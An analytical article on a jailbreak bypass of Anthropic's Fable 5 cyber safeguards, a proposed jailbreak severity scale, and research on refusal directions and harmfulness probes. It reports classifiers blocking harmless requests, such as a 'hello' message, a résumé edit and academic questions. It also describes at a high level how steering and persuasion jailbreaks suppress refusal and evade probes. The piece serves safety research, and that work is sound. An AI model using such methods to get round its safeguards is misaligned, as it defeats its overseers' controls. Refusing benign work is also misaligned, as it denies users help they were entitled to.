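Anthropic and the officials were partly judging different things. Anthropic compared what the researchers had obtained with what other models could produce. Officials seem to have been more concerned with what the underlying model could do without its safeguards. One told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. A bypass that works on small vulnerabilities might also work on bigger ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it has not published the tests behind that claim.

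The exploit code is also harder to dismiss than the list of vulnerabilities under Anthropic's rules, because Anthropic's later description of the cyber safeguards lists exploit development as a high-risk activity that it expects Fable 5 to block. A simple demonstration may not count as exploit development, but the line between the two is not obvious.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed some of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. Developers cannot tell which reports to deal with first, and governments have no standard for when to act. While the models were offline, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, after Fable 5 returned:

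| Level | Name |
|---|---|
| CJS-0 | Informational |
| CJS-1 | Low |
| CJS-2 | Medium |
| CJS-3 | High |
| CJS-4 | Critical |

Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. To place a jailbreak on the scale, an assessor adds up scores for the same four factors as in the Frontier Model Forum's draft: capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with the tools already available.

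The total sets a minimum level. Assessors can assign a higher one, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix or has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity.

Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 with no further assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

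If Anthropic is right that other models could do everything in Amazon's report, that bypass would also be a CJS-0, however easy it was to find or use. That makes sense as a measure of added risk, but because the baseline includes rival models, a jailbreak's score can fall just because another company has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Someone also has to decide what counts as widely available, and in June Anthropic and the government disagreed on much the same question.

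### The price of a wide margin

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it stops the specific technique in over 99% of cases. This figure does not measure how well the classifier handles new techniques, and Anthropic does not say how many variations it tried. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

It added to a burden that was already heavy by design. Anthropic had set the classifiers to catch many requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It calls this a safety margin, and it made Fable 5's wider than that of any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, since a weak one may only unlock requests that were harmless anyway. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

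| Category | Examples | Treatment by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
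| Benign use | Debugging, managing patches, analysing existing malware | Allow, apart from false positives |

The categories are hard for a classifier to apply. Whether a vulnerability search is high-risk depends on whether other models could find the same flaw, which the classifier cannot determine from the conversation. Without the kind of vetting that Mythos Preview's partners went through, it also cannot reliably distinguish a real attack from penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its systems.

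At launch, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8. The figure covers all the fallback classifiers, including those for biology and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Because it is a share of sessions, it can't be compared with the 0.05% of exchanges that the weapons cascade flagged in its trial on Sonnet 4.5. For example, if a session has 20 exchanges and each has an independent 0.25% chance of being flagged, about 4.9% of sessions will include at least one flag.

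Some users fared much worse. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report from a customer whose sessions nearly all switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn, including one where he typed only "hello!". Such regular failures on one account look more like a fault than the result of a cautious threshold. Another user could not get help editing a security architect's résumé. In a small unofficial test, seconds0 found that the safeguard blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The test is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it suggests that students and researchers in some fields could be switched often.

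The blogger thezvi defends the trade-off in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 with weaker safeguards, so the realistic alternative to using Opus 5% of the time was using it all the time. This is convincing for most customers. A virologist gained almost nothing from the launch, but could still use Opus 4.8 as before.

### How Anthropic narrowed the blocks

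Biology had the broadest restrictions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it did not yet have a classifier that could separate dangerous research from the rest. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained it. On 7 August, Anthropic reported that the update had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

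Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly go through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't say how many such requests it misses, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from more accurate classification and how much from a more lenient cutoff. Anthropic's post also doesn't mention a probe, so the biology safeguard may not work like the cyber one.

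The main cybersecurity change was to the rules. Anthropic allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code with Opus 5, which it describes in a system card of 24 July as less capable overall than Fable 5. In September, it extended that exception to Fable 5.1.

Most of what the Amazon researchers achieved in June was finding vulnerabilities. Less than three months later, Anthropic was allowing everyone to look for vulnerabilities in source code with a model at least as capable. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor. It also makes classification easier, because the result no longer depends on whether another model could have found the same flaw. The classifiers still have to detect when a user moves from finding a flaw to exploiting it.

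### Which stage missed it

Anthropic has not said whether the probe or the second classifier let the Amazon researchers' requests through. The same is unknown for the one high-risk vulnerability in the weapons bounty. Both stages may have worked as trained, if requests like these counted as acceptable in the training data.

Anthropic's description of the fix doesn't establish which stage changed. The company announced an "improved safety classifier", but it often uses "classifier" for the whole system, so the phrase could refer to either stage or both. Retraining the second classifier alone would have worked only if the probe was already escalating almost all of these exchanges. Otherwise, Anthropic would also have had to retrain the probe or lower its threshold. The extra false positives on coding are consistent with any of these changes.

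The case is therefore weak evidence about probes in particular, but better evidence about the cascade as a whole. The cascade blocked almost all attacks before launch, but UK AISI partly bypassed it within hours and Amazon within days. Anthropic then blocked the reported technique in under three weeks by training a classifier, without replacing Fable 5. That speed is an advantage of keeping the safeguard separate from the model, though the fix also interrupted ordinary programmers more often.

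## How much the probes owe to research on refusal

A probe can catch a jailbreak only if the model's activations still show that the request is harmful when the model fails to refuse it. Research on open models suggests that the activations often do. But the two probe papers of January 2026 don't cite the main studies of refusal, and their designs owe more to older work on probing.

### One direction for refusal

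A direction in activation space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across a list of activations. A token's activations can follow this pattern strongly, weakly or not at all. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal depends largely on one such direction in each of 13 open chat models. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

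When the researchers strengthened this direction, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". When they suppressed it, the models answered many harmful requests that they normally refuse. The direction therefore helps to cause refusals.

The researchers warn that the result may not hold for proprietary models or larger ones. They also don't claim to know what the direction represents. They found it by comparing a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, so it could represent "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal. This uncertainty matters because, if harm and refusal were the same signal, a jailbreak that suppressed refusal would also hide the harm from probes.

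Later studies found that refusal involves more than one direction. According to a review of the field in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and others showed in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of requests beyond the model's abilities, and reports a different direction for each. But steering the model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

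### Harmfulness as a separate signal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a signal of harm distinct from refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token before the answer in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2). Only a few formatting tokens separate the two positions.

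They measured whether a request's activations were closer to those of typical harmful or typical harmless requests:

$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

Here $h$ is the vector of activations at the end of the request, and each $\mu$ is an average over example requests. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A positive $s$ means the request looks more like the harmful examples. The researchers averaged this score over all layers.

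The most informative requests were the ones the models handled wrongly, which were harmful requests they accepted and harmless requests they refused. At the end of the request, their activations mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful. Just before the answer, they grouped instead by whether the model was going to refuse.

These groupings show only a correlation, so the researchers also changed the activations. Strengthening either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. To separate the two effects, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No".

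For a harmless request, the correct reply is "No", which is also a typical way to refuse. Strengthening the harmfulness direction moved the replies towards "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful, whereas strengthening the refusal direction generally left them at "No". This difference is good evidence that the two directions carry different information in these models.

### What a jailbreak leaves behind

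Suppose that a jailbreak lowers a model's activations by an amount $a$ along the refusal direction and changes nothing else. If the probe's list of weights has length 1, its score changes by

$$\Delta z = -a\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the probe's weights and the refusal direction. On Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was about 0.1. If a probe's weights lay along the harmfulness direction, a drop of 5 in the refusal signal would lower its score by only 0.5. If the cosine were 0.8, the score would fall by 4, and the probe might miss the attack.

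Training a probe on harm labels does not guarantee the smaller drop. Models normally refuse harmful requests, so a probe trained only on requests could learn to detect refusal and still do well on its training data. Checking for this requires measuring how well the harm signal holds up when a model has been fooled into complying.

Zhao and colleagues ran such a test by using the sign of their harmfulness score as a classifier, which they call Latent Guard. It needed only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate language model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content, on requests that each model had handled wrongly. The first number in each cell is the harmfulness score's accuracy and the second is Llama Guard's, in percent:

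| Requests | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that add a meaningless suffix | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Jailbreaks that use a template | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Jailbreaks that use persuasion | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Harmful requests accepted without a jailbreak | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmless requests refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

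The signal often survived, since the score caught at least 91% of the successful suffix attacks on every model. But persuasion sometimes made a request look harmless inside the model as well, and the score missed from a quarter to more than half of the persuasion attacks. This fits Google's results, where the selected probe missed rewritten requests far more often than published jailbreaks.

The comparison with Llama Guard is less useful for judging a safeguard, because the researchers did not set the two classifiers to the same false positive rate. On Llama 3, the harmfulness score flagged 21.5% of the harmless requests in the last row, though these were unusually hard cases, chosen because the model had refused them.

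Other studies differ on how much of the signal survives a jailbreak. *JBShield* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts activate much the same concepts as plainly harmful prompts. On one model, these concepts corresponded to words such as "caution" and "warning". *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines harmful requests paraphrased to look innocent. When these succeeded, the activation of features linked to refusal dropped substantially. The features linked to harm also seemed to change in Gemma, but less so in Llama.

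The sharpest disagreement concerns Vicuna 13B, an open chat model. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) read harmfulness from its activations with over 90% accuracy, even under two jailbreaks. One jailbreak got past the model's refusals about half the time, and the other in the vast majority of cases. But *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful jailbreaks significantly reduced the harmfulness signal in most of the models it covers, most of all in Vicuna 13B.

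Both results can be true, because a signal can weaken without disappearing and the two studies used different jailbreaks. Suppose a request has a cosine of 0.60 with the harmful average and 0.30 with the harmless one, so $s$ is 0.30. If a jailbreak changes these to 0.50 and 0.40, $s$ falls by two-thirds to 0.10, but a classifier with a threshold of zero still flags the request. A probe with a higher threshold would be more likely to miss it.

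### Evidence from the production probes

Neither Cunningham, Wei and colleagues nor Kramár and colleagues report a direct test of this explanation, so their published results provide only indirect evidence. A direct test would measure the refusal signal and the probe's score on the same jailbreaks, to see whether the score stays high as the refusal signal falls.

The best evidence comes from Google's rewritten cyber requests, all of which had drawn a harmful answer from Gemini. The selected probe still flagged about 58% of them, so some sign of harm was detectable in those requests even though Gemini had answered them. However, the researchers did not measure the refusal signal, and the probe may have been responding to the subject of cybersecurity rather than to harm.

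Anthropic's test on stored red-teaming exchanges is harder to interpret, because the researchers do not say how many of the exchanges contain a harmful answer from Claude. If many of the replies were harmless, the probe missed a larger share of the harmful answers than its 1.4% attack success rate suggests.

The probe also monitors Claude's answer. To write a dangerous procedure, a model has to represent the procedure in its activations, even if it didn't represent the request as harmful. A probe on the answer could therefore work even if a jailbreak had erased the signal that Zhao's team found at the end of the request. Their explanation matters more for Google's probe, which monitors only the request.

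### The case for credit

Anthropic calls its probes "a technique that builds on our interpretability research", which studies what happens inside models. In the same post, it says that when Claude processes a dubious request, its activations reflect something like "this seems harmful" before it has formulated a response. Zhao's team reported a similar signal of harm in open models, one that comes before the decision to refuse and is separate from it.

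There is a stronger case that the probes owe something to the 2023 work on representation engineering, which studies and controls models through their activations. Zou and colleagues found the harmfulness signal in Vicuna with 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions and showed that it persisted under jailbreaks. As a defence, they amplified the signal only when it was already present, so that harmless requests would be mostly unaffected. Under the more effective of the two jailbreaks tested, the share of harmful instructions that the model refused rose from 16% to 83%. The share of harmless instructions that it followed fell from 98% to 92%.

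This is close to the idea behind a misuse probe. If a jailbreak caused a harmful request to be represented as harmless throughout the model, reading the activations would add little to reading the answer. Zou's team gave developers an early reason to think that the activations would reveal more than the answer, eight months before the paper by Arditi's team.

### What the two papers cite

Both probe papers cite Zou's team but neither cites Arditi's or Zhao's. The table shows what each paper uses the earlier work for:

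| Earlier work | Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Kramár and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alain and Bengio (2016) | Source for linear probes | Origin of probing and of the linear probe |
| Zou and colleagues | Source for linear probes and for detecting harm | Adapting probes into safety monitors |
| Arditi and colleagues | Not cited | Not cited |
| Zhao and colleagues | Not cited | Not cited |

Anthropic's researchers mention the work of Zou's team twice, both times in a list with other work on probes, and do not discuss its finding about jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues are more specific about its role in the history, crediting it with turning a diagnostic technique into a way of monitoring for safety.

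The Google paper is more specific about where its components came from. It credits the attention probe to Kantamneni and others, who introduced it in a 2025 study of whether sparse autoencoders are useful. It traces the two-stage cascade to Viola and Jones, who in 2001 sped up object detection in images with a first stage that took little computation. Taking the highest score over a short window has precedents in text classification from 2011 and 2014. None of these ideas depends on knowing how a language model refuses.

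A reference list records only the influences that researchers acknowledge. They may have absorbed an idea from colleagues or thought it too familiar to cite. Still, both papers explain their design choices at length, and it would be odd to leave out the refusal direction if it had determined one of those choices.

### Training on harm instead of refusal

The way the probes are trained is the strongest evidence that they don't owe much to research on refusal. The labels on Anthropic's training exchanges depend on written rules about content, not on whether Claude refused, so a researcher who had never heard of the refusal direction could train the same probe.

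The details of the probes' design, such as Anthropic's training loss and the architecture AlphaEvolve found for Google, came mostly from trial and error. Anthropic's probe did best when it read every layer, so the researchers didn't need to locate a mechanism first. This is consistent with the refusal research, because a probe that reads every layer may well end up using a harmfulness direction like the one Zhao's team found. Training would find that direction automatically.

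The probes may not need a model that has learned to refuse. In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues tested their designs on the base version of Gemma 2 9B, which had not been trained as a chat assistant. On four public datasets about ethics, the median AUROC of an attention probe was between 0.94 and 1.00 (guessing scores 0.5). These results suggest that models learn a good deal about right and wrong from ordinary text, before any refusal training. However, the tasks were not about misuse, and a base model might represent dangerous requests less clearly.

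More detailed explanations of activations have not produced better detectors either. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers hope that people will be able to understand what each feature means. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent. This may be because an autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations in general and loses some information, while a probe learns directly from the labels.

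Sparse autoencoders have been more useful for explaining refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used them to explain why different refusal directions had such similar effects. It found a core of features common to all kinds of refusal, and others that were specific to one kind and shaped its style. This better explains how a model refuses, but it is of little use to a developer screening traffic if a weighted sum of the raw activations detects harm more accurately.

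### Debts to methods, explanations and people

The probes' methods draw heavily on earlier probing research and very little on research on refusal. The most obvious feature they share with refusal research is comparing activations on harmful and harmless examples, but Zou's team was already doing this in 2023, and Arditi and colleagues describe finding directions from such contrasts as an established technique. Neither company's design follows Zhao's main practical suggestion, to read harmfulness at the last token of the request, because both probes combine scores from many tokens.

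Refusal research contributes more to explaining why probes work. It plausibly explains how a model can comply with a request while its activations still mark the request as harmful. It also suggests that probes will fail where persuasion weakens the harm signal itself. But the direct evidence is mixed and comes from small open models, and neither company reports using the explanation to design its probe. The explanation could still become useful, for example by helping developers choose which attacks to test next.

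The connections between people are much closer. Neel Nanda was the main supervisor of the refusal-direction project and advised Google's probe project throughout. Arthur Conmy, whom Arditi's team thanks for general support, proposed the Google project and wrote the final paper. Nanda and Joshua Engels, another of the Google authors, also worked on the study that introduced the attention probe.

Hoagy Cunningham, who led the work on probe methods at Anthropic, was also first author of a 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders that Arditi and colleagues cite. Ethan Perez and Mrinank Sharma, who helped supervise the Anthropic project, had co-written a 2024 study of classifiers that use sparse autoencoder features. These links make Anthropic's statement about its interpretability research believable, although the company does not name the research it means.

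The link between Anthropic's probes and refusal research in particular is weaker. Nina Panickssery first proposed looking for a linear refusal direction, and the 2024 paper lists her as an Anthropic employee. She is neither an author of the company's probe paper nor thanked in it.

It is harder to judge how much, if anything, the probes owe to shared tools. Kramár and colleagues thank five people for "foundational engineering tooling", but don't say what it was or whether it came from interpretability work. Experience reading a large model's activations would help anyone build a probe, whatever they were studying when they gained it. Both teams clearly had that experience, and it came from interpretability research in general, where the work on refusal is only a small part.
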